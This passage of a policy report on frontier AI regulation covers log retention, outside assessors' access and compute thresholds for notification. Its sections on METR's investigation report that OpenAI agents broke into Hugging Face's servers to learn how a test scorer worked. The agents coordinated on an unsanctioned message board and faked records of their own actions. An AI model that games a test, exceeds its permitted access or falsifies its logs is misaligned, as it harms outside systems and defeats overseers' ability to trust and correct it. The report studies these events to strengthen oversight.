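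| 10,000 agents, text and screenshots | 6,350 TB | 3,170 TB | 31,700 TB | $7.6 million |
| 1 million agents, text | 3,940 TB | 1,970 TB | 19,700 TB | $4.7 million |
| 1 million agents, text and screenshots | 635,000 TB | 317,000 TB | 3.2 million TB | $762 million |

If each agent costs $1 an hour to run, another invented figure, a million agents cost $8.8 billion a year. Text logs would add about 0.05% to that, and text with screenshots would add nearly 9%. A rule that kept text for five years and screenshots for six months would cost about $80 million in the largest case. Logging software can also save everything the model rereads at each step, which might make the text logs fifty times larger. Saving only the new text avoids this, and the rest can be rebuilt from earlier entries.

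If the volume of new logs doubles every year, extending the retention period from one year to five less than doubles the storage needed. The last five years together hold 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + 1/16, or about 1.94 times the latest year's logs. The larger costs are probably in searching the logs, securing them and removing personal data.

### Privacy, trade secrets and dangerous material

Agent logs and transcripts can contain users' medical questions, their employers' files and the contents of any system the agent entered. The log of a data breach may contain a copy of the stolen data. The GDPR allows organisations to keep personal data only for as long as they need it for their purpose. The AI Act's six-month rule for logs applies unless data protection law provides otherwise, and the Code's five-year rule for incident records is also subject to other EU law.

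A binding rule would make it easier for developers to justify keeping records that contain personal data. The GDPR allows an organisation to process personal data where EU or member state law requires it, but a company following a voluntary code needs another justification. An American state law would not count, so a Californian duty to keep logs would not by itself justify keeping those of European users.

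Blanket preservation has already caused a dispute. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The *New York Times* and other publishers wanted the output as evidence in their copyright case. OpenAI objected that users relied on its promise to erase deleted chats within 30 days. The duty to preserve new output ended that September. A retention rule for agents can avoid much of this conflict by keeping what the user wrote for a shorter time than the record of what the agent did, unless there has been an incident.

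Trade secrets are a smaller obstacle, because retention does not require publication. The developer can publish a redacted version and keep the full one, as the state laws already provide. New York's final text does not specify who may see the full version, but the early print of the bill gave the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division access on request. An outside assessor would need similar access to compare the published version with the full one.

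A transcript in which a model explains how to make a pathogen more transmissible is good evidence about the model but also a hazard. The developer can keep the prompts and scores with its ordinary test records and store the answers separately, encrypted and accessible only to a few named people. Weights are even more sensitive, because anyone who steals them has the model itself. Keeping only the released version and a few checkpoints, all offline, would let investigators test the model again while leaving fewer copies to steal.

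The records also need protection from the models. The Code's definition of insider threats includes AI models as well as employees, so developers should store logs where the agents being logged cannot edit them. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file, lets an investigator detect any later changes. The Code's Transparency chapter includes a measure on the quality, integrity and security of documentation, as AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes, but that measure covers model documentation rather than agent logs.

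Setting different retention periods for different types of record deals with most of these conflicts. A developer might keep decision records and framework versions for ten years, evaluation transcripts for five, and routine agent logs for six months. Once it has reason to suspect an incident, it would stop deleting any relevant records.

The freeze can preserve only records that still exist when it begins, so the routine retention period has to be longer than the time a developer takes to notice a problem. In the Australian Medicare case, OpenAI learned of the access 44 to 74 days after it happened. Under a 30-day rule, the logs of 18 June would have disappeared on 18 July, before OpenAI knew of the access. A 90-day rule would have kept them until 16 September, six days after the Australian government found out, and a six-month rule until 18 December.

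The freeze should apply to more events than the states' definition of a critical safety incident covers, since that definition mostly requires injury or catastrophic harm. A credible complaint from an outsider whose systems a model may have entered should be enough to start it. If the complaint turns out to be wrong, the developer will only have had to store some logs for a few extra months.

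## Access for outside assessors and government

A developer can keep every record the law requires without anyone outside the company reading them. Nuclear and offshore regulators send their own inspectors, but AI regulators have few, so lawmakers rely heavily on third-party assessors, who are people or organizations independent of the developer. Some carry out audits, which check whether the company followed its rules, and others evaluate the models themselves.

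A law on outside assessment can fix three things:

- entry, meaning that someone from outside gets in, and how often;
- the terms of access, meaning what they may see and for how long;
- the test content, meaning what they must test and by what method.

A fixed rule works well for requiring that outside assessors and government be given access, only partly for setting the terms of that access, and hardly at all for specifying what they test. The reasons depend on what an assessor can learn from each kind of access.

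### What each kind of access can show

| Access | What the assessor can conclude | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only, as a customer would send them | The released model does something dangerous, or its safeguards fail | Whether a refusal reflects inability or a safeguard |
| A version without the usual safeguards | Roughly what the model could do for someone who evades or removes them | Whether the developer's own tests and decisions were sound |
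| Internal documents, logs and staff | Whether the developer followed its framework, and what it knew when | Abilities that nobody at the company tested |
| Weights | The result of almost any test the assessor can devise, including further training | Why managers decided as they did |

Querying a model can prove that a danger exists, but it is a poor way to rule one out. Suppose an assessor asks a model for dangerous help 300 times and never gets it. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of 300 straight failures would be about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰), so the assessor can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. As a rule of thumb, *n* failures with no successes give an upper limit of 3/*n*, so 3,000 failures would give 0.1%. At that rate, a malicious user who made 100,000 attempts could still succeed about 100 times. The limit also applies only to prompts like those the assessor tried,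 and a more skilled attacker might do better.

Testing a model without its safeguards removes one source of doubt about its capabilities, because filters and trained refusals no longer hide them. Such testing matters most for assessing the risk from theft, since anyone who steals the weights can remove the safeguards.

In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that a rigorous audit requires more than querying a model. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) also want evaluators to study a model's internals, which may reveal risks that its answers do not, and look for secure ways to do this. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the EU's Code of Practice already gives examples of adequate access that include a model's activations (the numbers it computes while working), its chains of thought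 (the reasoning it writes before answering) and the version with the fewest safeguards.

Access to documents and staff is a different kind of access from access to the model, rather than a deeper level of it. An assessor who holds the weights can learn a great deal about the model, but can't learn from them whether a safety team objected to its release. Checking compliance with a framework mainly requires the documents, while measuring a dangerous ability mainly requires the model.

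### METR's six days at OpenAI

After the attack on Hugging Face, outsiders had an unusual chance to use several kinds of access at once. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They read the agents' message board, went through about 1,300 transcripts with unedited chains of thought, and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers.

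With this material, METR could explain why the agents broke into Hugging Face, whose own servers could have shown the break-in but not the reasons for it. The agents were trying to pass a hacking test, and many had tasks that were impossible as set. They broke in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Over 90% of the agents active on the board when the attack began soon joined in, and their reasoning showed that they knew it was outside their task. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of the agents' own actions, though METR found only small trials of the technique.

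The length of access mattered too. OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit, with about 285 transcripts it had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. METR noted the gaps in this set, and for the last visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. During that visit the team learned that a word it had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects was an agent's name.

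METR was frank about the limits:

- OpenAI chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July. Agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and they went on compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.
- The agreed questions left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned fixes were adequate.
- The team could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI had shut down and encrypted, and could not search OpenAI's systems directly.
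- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed thirty word-for-word extracts from the agents' reasoning, where METR's private report had over 100.
- There was too much text for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the attacking agents ran on that model, and METR could not rule out that it misled them.

The second limit excluded much of what METR considers necessary. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a thorough investigation should also trace misbehaviour to its cause, including any cause in training.

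Voluntary access also affected how METR wrote its report. METR acknowledged in a footnote that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced its judgement calls on drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions, and nothing in the report suggests that it hid a finding. But an organisation that needs an invitation has a reason to be tactful even if it takes no money, and a legal right of entry would remove that reason.

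### Entry

Illinois is the only American state that gives outsiders a right of access. It will require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large if that is later. The Paypers reported a start date one year earlier. California and New York do not require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They require large developers to describe how they use third parties, which a developer could satisfy by describing very little.

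| Instrument | Who gets in | When | What they examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Auditor the developer retains | Yearly from 2028 | Compliance with the Act and internal controls |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Independent external evaluators | When the developer assesses a model's systemic risks, with two exceptions | The model |
| EU AI Act | European Commission, or experts it appoints | When documents do not settle compliance, or to investigate systemic risk | The model |
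| FRONTIER Act, July text: large developers | Auditor the developer retains | Yearly | Compliance with the developer's own framework |
| FRONTIER Act, July text: very large developers | Verifier licensed by the Commerce Department | Continuing, with a report at least every 6 months | Whether the framework and safeguards are adequate |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Regularly | The developer and its models |
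| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency (NSA) | Before release, for 30 days and possibly 30 more | Cyber, chemical, biological and radiological threats |
| Executive order of 2 June 2026 (voluntary) | Federal government | For up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model | Frontier models the order covers |

None of the three bills is law, and Anthropic's is still a private draft. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, after which sponsors would have to reintroduce the other two. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Lau and colleagues think it is unclear what form any AI legislation would take. Outside audits have some industry support. On 15 September OpenAI backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, the first time it had supported a federal requirement for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits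 of AI models*.

A requirement to grant entry does well on the tests for a fixed rule. An official can check compliance from a contract, visit dates and a signed report. The rule requires the visit itself, so it relies little on a proxy that could drift from its purpose. The requirement should also last. The US Securities Act of 1933 required companies selling securities to the public to have independent accountants certify their accounts. That duty survives, although accountants and regulators have rewritten the standards behind it many times.

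The Code of Practice shows how exceptions can weaken outside assessors' access. The first draft called for independent experts, including the AI Office and outside evaluators among others, to test models before deployment, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models*. Under the final Code, a company can skip external evaluation if it has shown, partly by comparing benchmark scores, that its model is as safe as another that has already been through the process, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. Both exceptions are sensible for a small company with an unremarkable model. At the frontier, however, the first depends on tests that may no longer distinguish between the best models, and the second gives companies a reason not to search hard. A better rule would require a company that cannot find an evaluator to tell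 the AI Office, which could then send its own.

The Commission has been able to demand access to models since 2 August 2026, when its enforcement powers began (ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives the timetable). Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can appoint independent experts and request access through an interface or by other technical means, including to source code. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

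The timing of access needs as much care as the right to it. The American AI Security Act and the executive order both schedule review before release, but the model behind about 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. A review tied to release would have missed it. A yearly or six-monthly visit would have covered it if the visitors could examine internal models. The verifiers in the FRONTIER Act could do so, because the bill extends their work to risks from internal use. The bill would also let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment after a critical safety incident, so an investigation like METR's would not have depended on an invitation.

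### Terms of access

Legislators can fix a minimum list of what assessors see and add an open clause to cover everything else. The version of SB 315 published by the Illinois General Assembly gives the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary", which is an open standard, and requires that these include unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the Act, which is a fixed rule. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, released by Representative Trahan, adds access to personnel and systems. This addition is valuable because, for example, an engineer can tell an auditor that everyone ignored a sign-off rule that appears in the company's documents.

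Both texts let developers protect their secrets by banning auditors from taking notes or copying material. That is workable for a single policy document, but it would make an audit of 1,300 transcripts nearly worthless because the auditor could not support a finding afterwards. The FRONTIER Act lets developers impose only "reasonable", narrowly tailored security measures on its licensed verifiers, who must describe any material limit on their access in their reports.

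Every such law should include that last requirement. Developers meet it by reporting a fact, and it works for any technology. It also lets lawmakers leave much of the access list unspecified, since any refusal of a reasonable request will be on record.

Technical access is harder to list. A statute that named chains of thought would be useful today, but a future model might reason in a form that nobody can read. One alternative is a parity rule, which would give outside assessors whatever access the developer's own safety testers have. The required access would then change with the company's methods, and a developer could evade the rule only by restricting its own testers, which would weaken its safety testing. But parity would not have given METR access to the shut-down model, because OpenAI told METR that its own researchers could not use it either.

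Assessors also need to process data quickly enough. OpenAI first limited METR to 40 million tokens a minute (a token is a word or part of one) and raised the limit to 400 million for the last visit. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged 5 million tokens each, an assumed figure, one pass through them would take about 2 hours 40 minutes at the first rate and 16 minutes at the last. New questions and software errors can require dozens of passes, which would add days at the slower rate. A statute could not sensibly set a rate, because models and transcripts keep growing. Lawmakers could instead require enough capacity to finish the work in the time allowed and let the assessor report a shortfall.

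The time allowed for access can be a fixed number, but only a minimum protects the assessor. The executive order's "up to 30 days" is a maximum, so three days would comply. In the American AI Security Act, as MeriTalk describes it, the 30 days and possible extension also limit the government. Neither figure guarantees an assessor any time. METR's original two days would have left it with under a quarter of the transcripts it eventually saw. A minimum, perhaps ten working days from when the assessor has everything it needs, would stop a developer from handing over the model on the last afternoon.

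### Test content

A law can list the dangers to examine, such as help with biological weapons, but the list can be too short. The American AI Security Act covers serious cyber threats and chemical, biological and radiological weapons, according to MeriTalk. The NSA would probably have caught an ability to break into servers. It would have had less reason to look for agents that recruit one another and fake their own records, the behavior that made the Hugging Face attack so hard to reconstruct. Lawmakers can avoid this gap by making the list a minimum and requiring the assessor to add any other danger it finds serious.

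Fixing the method would be worse, because tests quickly become outdated and a developer can train a model to pass a test it knows in advance. The laws mostly delegate the choice of method. Illinois requires the auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", although the profession has barely begun to write such standards for frontier AI. The European Commission's Code expects signatories to use methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

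The FRONTIER Act uses licensing to settle which methods verifiers use. An applicant must file a plan setting out the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use and how it will keep them current. The Commerce Department can license the applicant only if it finds every part of the plan adequate, and must revoke the licence if changes in technology make the methods obsolete. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, prefers this to putting detailed technical standards into law, because verifiers can adapt as models and good practice change.

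His argument about speed is persuasive, but the approach requires officials who can recognise an obsolete method, because a department without them would license weak plans. Officials with that expertise could also write decent guidance. The bill provides for expert panels to advise on licences, but these would help only if their members do not mostly depend on the developers for work.

Approving plans one by one also means that two verifiers with different methods may reach different verdicts on similar models, and nobody could compare the results. The department could require a small common set of tests alongside each verifier's own, and replace those common tests often.

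### The embedded evaluator pledges

Voluntary offers of access have recently gone beyond short visits. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding third-party evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing this without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment.

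Unlike an auditor, who visits, an embedded evaluator stays on site. METR's team reached OpenAI 16 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, when OpenAI had already shut down the main model. Someone already on site might have seen the message board while the agents were still using it, or at least asked why so many supposedly isolated agents were storing strange files in a shared software repository. Embedding evaluators is the only form of entry that could help with detection, which reporting deadlines cannot speed up.

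Companies can break these pledges, as they can any promise. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* asserts that in the past two years all three leading developers have retreated from their safety promises or found ways around them, with no outside standard to stop them. ARI campaigns for mandatory rules, so it has reason to put this strongly. Even so, a pledge to give evaluators access commits a company to little if it can withdraw that access at any time.

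If a developer wrote its pledge into the safety framework that the states require it to publish and follow, breaking the pledge would be a violation. The developer could still delete the passage, but it would have to publish the change and the reasons for it within 30 days. A statute could settle questions that a pledge leaves to the developer's discretion, such as who chooses the evaluators, whether they may see unreleased models, and whether they can go to the regulator without asking the company.

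Evaluators who work inside a company for a long time will come to like the people they assess, and may start to see problems as the company does. Rotating evaluators every year or two would reduce this, though each rotation would lose some knowledge. It also makes sense for people other than the resident evaluators to carry out the yearly audit.

### Objections

Several objections apply to compulsory entry in any form, and they do not all have equally good answers.

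There may be too few people to do the assessments. ARI argues that no independent private assurance market yet exists, and wants the government to provide the service until one develops. Representative Gottheimer, who co-sponsors the American AI Security Act, argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews. But there are few developers. If six companies each needed two assessments a year, and each assessment occupied ten people for eight weeks, the work would take 6 × 2 × 10 × 8 = 960 person-weeks, or about 21 full-time staff. These inputs are guesses, and doubling both the team size and the duration would raise the total to about 84 staff. The people in short supply are those who know how to test dangerous abilities, and most of them could earn more at a developer.

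The FRONTIER Act deals with the shortage of verifiers by delaying the duty to retain one. A very large developer must retain a verifier within a year after the department licenses the first one with capacity to take on the work. The bill also requires a yearly report to Congress on the state of the market. The delay avoids an impossible demand, but the bill sets no deadline for licensing a verifier, so the duty might never start. A fixed rule would solve this by requiring a government team to do the assessments from a set date if no private verifier is ready.

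Payment is a more serious problem. In Illinois and under the FRONTIER Act, the developer chooses and pays its assessor. For the yearly audits, both texts forbid financial interests between developer and auditor, and payment that depends on the result, but an auditor may still hope to be rehired. Evidence from another industry suggests that this matters. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) compared the usual system, in which factories hired their own pollution auditors, with one that assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution.

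AI legislators could copy this design by having developers pay into a fund and the regulator assign the assessor. With only a few qualified assessors, though, random selection would often pick the same one, and several may already have worked for the developer. Rechecking is easier to adopt, and the FRONTIER Act would already let the Under Secretary order a second assessment to reproduce the first one's findings. Assignment and rechecking can both be fixed rules because they are procedural and don't require agreement on how to test a model.

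Developers also fear leaks. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry resistance to the auditing and data-sharing provisions in an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act. Each outsider with access gives thieves another way to reach a model's weights, and stolen weights cannot be recovered. But assessors rarely need to take weights off site. METR worked on OpenAI's premises and read unredacted transcripts there, while OpenAI controlled what METR published. Keeping reviews on site, limiting access to named individuals and logging what each of them opens would contain most of the risk. The objection is stronger against any law that would put complete copies of several companies' models in one government building.

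Whether reviews cause unacceptable delay depends partly on when they start. A 30-day review that begins when training ends can overlap with the developer's own testing, but one that begins after the developer has finished testing adds a month, or two months if extended. The American AI Security Act also requires a new review after a substantial modification, and developers change their models often. Unless this requirement is drafted carefully, a company could spend much of the year in review.

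Developers can be worse off without a fixed review period. According to ARI, in June 2026 the Trump administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's most capable models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. A statutory limit gives a company a date to plan around. The Gottheimer bill allows deployment if the government misses its deadline, which protects developers from a slow agency, but an understaffed NSA would then approve models by default. Congress could require the agency to explain each missed deadline publicly to keep default approval from becoming routine.

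Finally, audits may become formalities. The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act, which includes following a framework that the developer wrote. A company that promised little could pass every year. New Zealand's private building certifiers were also following a procedure when they approved thousands of houses that later rotted. A rule guaranteeing access cannot prevent this, because it is satisfied whether the assessor investigates closely or only completes a checklist.

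Some of the FRONTIER Act's provisions have the opposite effect. Its verifiers must judge whether safeguards are adequate, and they send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, which leaves no time to negotiate the wording. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the verifier then has seven days to give a signed opinion on the answer. A verifier that has approved a model which proves unsafe can lose its licence. But the bill also shields licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except claims for death or serious injury through wilful misconduct. Few organisations would take the job without some protection, but this much leaves the threat of losing the licence as almost the only deterrent, and a department with only two or three verifiers on its list may hesitate to remove one.

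## Compute thresholds for notification

A regulator can examine a model only if it knows the model exists. Lawmakers want to hear about the most capable models well before release, and they have mostly chosen training compute as the trigger for notification. The developer estimates how many operations the training will take. If the estimate exceeds the threshold in the law, the developer must notify the authority, and duties on testing, security and incident reporting follow.

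### Figures and notification periods

| Text | Figure | Notice to the authority | Can the developer contest its status? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the figure or the developer learns that it will | Yes |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | None on crossing the figure | No |
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023, revoked January 2025) | More than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Continuing reports to the federal government | No |

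In the EU, the two-week notification period can start before training does. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) ask developers to estimate total training compute before the main pre-training run, in which a model learns general abilities from a large body of data. They can do this because they must reserve chips in advance. If the estimate is below 10²⁵, they must keep counting for the rest of the model's life, since later training adds to the total. The notice gives the estimate to two significant figures and describes how the developer reached it.

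The Commission can fine a developer that fails to notify, and can classify the model without the developer's help. It can also restrict a model's access to the EU market, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

Under California's SB 53, a developer becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to take past 10²⁶ operations, but it does not have to notify the state. The state may first learn of the model from the transparency report that the developer publishes on release. However, large developers must send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, which might reveal an unreleased model sooner.

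The EU's rules also have a gap, because the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses only for research before placing them on the market. A developer that never intended to release a model could therefore argue that it owed no notice. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model of this kind. A law that combined California's early coverage with the EU's two-week notice would have closed both gaps.

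### How a developer counts

The Commission accepts any method of estimation and describes two. A developer can work from its hardware, multiplying the number of chips (*N*), the time they run in seconds (*L*), their peak speed in operations per second (*H*) and the average share of that speed they achieve (*U*):

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

For Nvidia's widely used H100 chip, the guidelines use a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and assume 50% utilisation. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations take about 56 million chip-hours, or 117 days on a cluster of 20,000 chips. This would cost about $112 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. The EU's threshold is a tenth as large, so reaching it would take about 12 days on the same cluster and cost about $11 million.

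A developer can also work from the model. For large models that use all their parameters on every piece of text, the total is roughly

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. The six comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵. The Austrian regulator reached the same figure, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. The model is therefore above the EU's line and below California's.

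Deciding what to include is harder than the multiplication. As a general rule, the guidelines count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. That includes:

- pre-training and all later fine-tuning;
- generating synthetic training data that is not public, including discarded samples (a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps ten counts all 100);
- the training of any existing model whose weights the developer merges into the new one.

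They leave out:

- testing, such as evaluations and red-teaming;
- research whose only benefit is what people learn from it;
- training a larger "parent" model whose answers the developer uses to teach a smaller one, a technique known as distillation;
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning.

SB 53, like New York's law, counts the compute used for later modifications such as reinforcement learning, but it does not mention synthetic data or distillation. The same model could therefore have different compute totals under EU and California rules.

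The Commission accepts compute estimates with an error of up to 30% either way. A developer that honestly reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP may therefore have used 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is above the 10²⁵ threshold. This matters little if crossing the threshold only requires the developer to notify the Commission, but it matters more if crossing it triggers many expensive duties.

Companies that modify someone else's model need a separate rule. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the Commission's indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original is a model with systemic risk and the company cannot find out its total compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ instead. Both thresholds rest on the assumption that a big change in ability takes a lot of compute, which is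 often untrue of reinforcement learning.

### Contesting the classification

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The developer can contest this when it notifies the Commission, but must supply the evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results. It cannot rely on its safeguards, because the Commission considers that a dangerous model still needs supervision even if its safeguards are good. The developer's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the model drops out of the class, but the developer must notify again if the facts change substantially.

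The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific advisers. The developer can ask for a reassessment six months after the designation.

These powers let the Commission correct cases where the threshold wrongly includes a weak model or misses a strong one. SB 53 has no equivalent, so only the 10²⁶-operation threshold determines whether a model is a frontier model, however capable it is. But the Commission needs staff who can judge benchmark evidence in each contested case, and a fixed number is supposed to spare the regulator that work.

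The EU's test for rebuttal has another flaw. It judges whether a model is "high-impact" against the best models at the time, but the harm a model can do does not shrink when a better one appears. If a model can give real help with a biological weapon in 2026, a developer that trains an equally capable one in 2029 might correctly show that its model is far behind the frontier and so escape the class. The Commission could still designate the model, but someone would first have to notice it.

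### Why lawmakers chose compute

In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues give several reasons for basing thresholds on compute, besides a developer's ability to estimate it in advance. More compute has generally produced more capable models, and nobody can train a model without it. An inspector can check the total afterwards. Training runs that use a lot of compute cost millions of dollars, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies.

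Most alternatives to compute thresholds, such as the number of users or the harm a model has already caused, can be measured only after release, which is too late. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written in 2024 after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, argues that regulators could avoid using compute only by testing every new model for dangerous abilities. That would cost start-ups a great deal, and most of the models tested would be ones nobody expects to be dangerous.

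Compute is hard to check because an inspector cannot work out the total by using the model, and needs the developer's training logs, chip records or cloud bills. Transformer considers it very unlikely that a company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it. Lying does seem unlikely, but a developer could more easily reduce the reported total by interpreting generously which compute it may leave out.

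### How capable models fall below the line

A compute threshold that lawmakers set to cover a given ability works for a limited time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed score on language benchmarks halved about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold fall each year. The table also shows a sixfold annual fall, slightly faster than the top of their range, to allow for faster progress.

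| Time from now | Compute needed if it falls 3-fold a year | If it falls 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 year | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 years | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

If a capability needs *C* operations now and the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, it drops below a threshold *T* after

ln(*C*/*T*) / ln(*g*)

years. A capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP now drops below the EU's line after about 25 months at the slower rate and 15 months at the faster one. If it first appears in a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶, it drops below California's line after about 18 months or 11 months.

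Both rates are uncertain because language benchmarks don't directly measure dangerous abilities, and the compute needed for hacking or biology might fall at a different rate. The same improvements make the largest models better, so a new dangerous ability will probably still appear first in a model that used a lot of compute. A threshold is therefore better at catching the first model with such an ability than at tracking its spread to smaller models. Transformer defends thresholds only for the first purpose and leaves open whether the threshold should later rise to keep up with the frontier or fall to cover smaller models that become dangerous.

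DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported using about 2.8 million GPU-hours to train its V3 model on the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. Under the Commission's assumptions about speed and utilisation, that is about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the EU's threshold. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it built from V3 with relatively little further training. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many mathematics and coding tests, and anyone could download it.

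### Changes in how developers build models

When governments first proposed compute thresholds, developers were thought to use about 99% of training compute for pre-training. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, trace the rise in compute used after pre-training to o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason through a question before answering. By mid-2025, observers estimated that developers used 10 to 20% of compute after pre-training, and many expected that share to rise.

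Both the EU and California count reinforcement learning operations toward their compute thresholds and give them the same weight as pre-training operations, even though an operation of reinforcement learning can add much more capability. A model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations of pre-training and 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning stays below California's threshold, yet it may well outperform a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations of pre-training alone.

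In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier, although GPT-5 was the stronger model. If so, a notification threshold set between the two totals would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed GPT-5. OpenAI seems to have put its effort into reinforcement learning instead of a larger pre-training run. The estimate relies on indirect evidence because OpenAI does not publish its compute totals. Epoch also expected compute growth to resume with GPT-6, which would make the reversal temporary.

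Compute at the time of use is a bigger omission. A model like o1 does better on many tasks when it has longer to think, and training thresholds don't count the compute this uses. The number of copies matters too. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether hundreds of small models working together are less dangerous than one large model. The Hugging Face attack, in which about 700 agents took part, suggests that they often aren't. OpenAI could not have predicted the attack in a notice sent before training, because the number of agents depended on how it later used the model.

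Distillation is the easiest way to stay below the threshold. A developer could train a parent model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, keep it in-house and sell a smaller model trained on the parent's answers with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission's guidelines do not count the parent's training compute toward the smaller model's total. California's wording probably does not either, since the smaller model is new rather than a modified version of the parent. The Commission might still treat the two models as stages of one, because it interprets "model" broadly, or it could designate the smaller model.

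Other gaps may open as AI systems take over more research. The guidelines exclude compute that improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans", but leave open whether such compute counts when an AI system finds the better training method. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a much more efficient successor designed by a covered model should also be covered, whatever compute it used. They also point out that a model which keeps learning after release would blur the line between training and use, and that counting all the compute used to run it would make the total nearly meaningless.

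The obvious fix is to count more kinds of compute toward the total, and Transformer suggests including reinforcement learning or even inference, the compute used to run a model. Reinforcement learning is straightforward to count. Inference grows with the number of customers, so counting it would put a popular model that answers simple questions over the threshold, while a dangerous model used privately by a small group would stay under it.

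### How ordinary models rise above it

Chips get faster and cheaper and investment grows, so more developers can afford a training run of any given size. In a 2025 forecast, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning estimated how many models would have passed each figure by the end of 2028:

| Threshold | Models above it by the end of 2028 (90% interval) |
|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 103 to 306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 45 to 148 |

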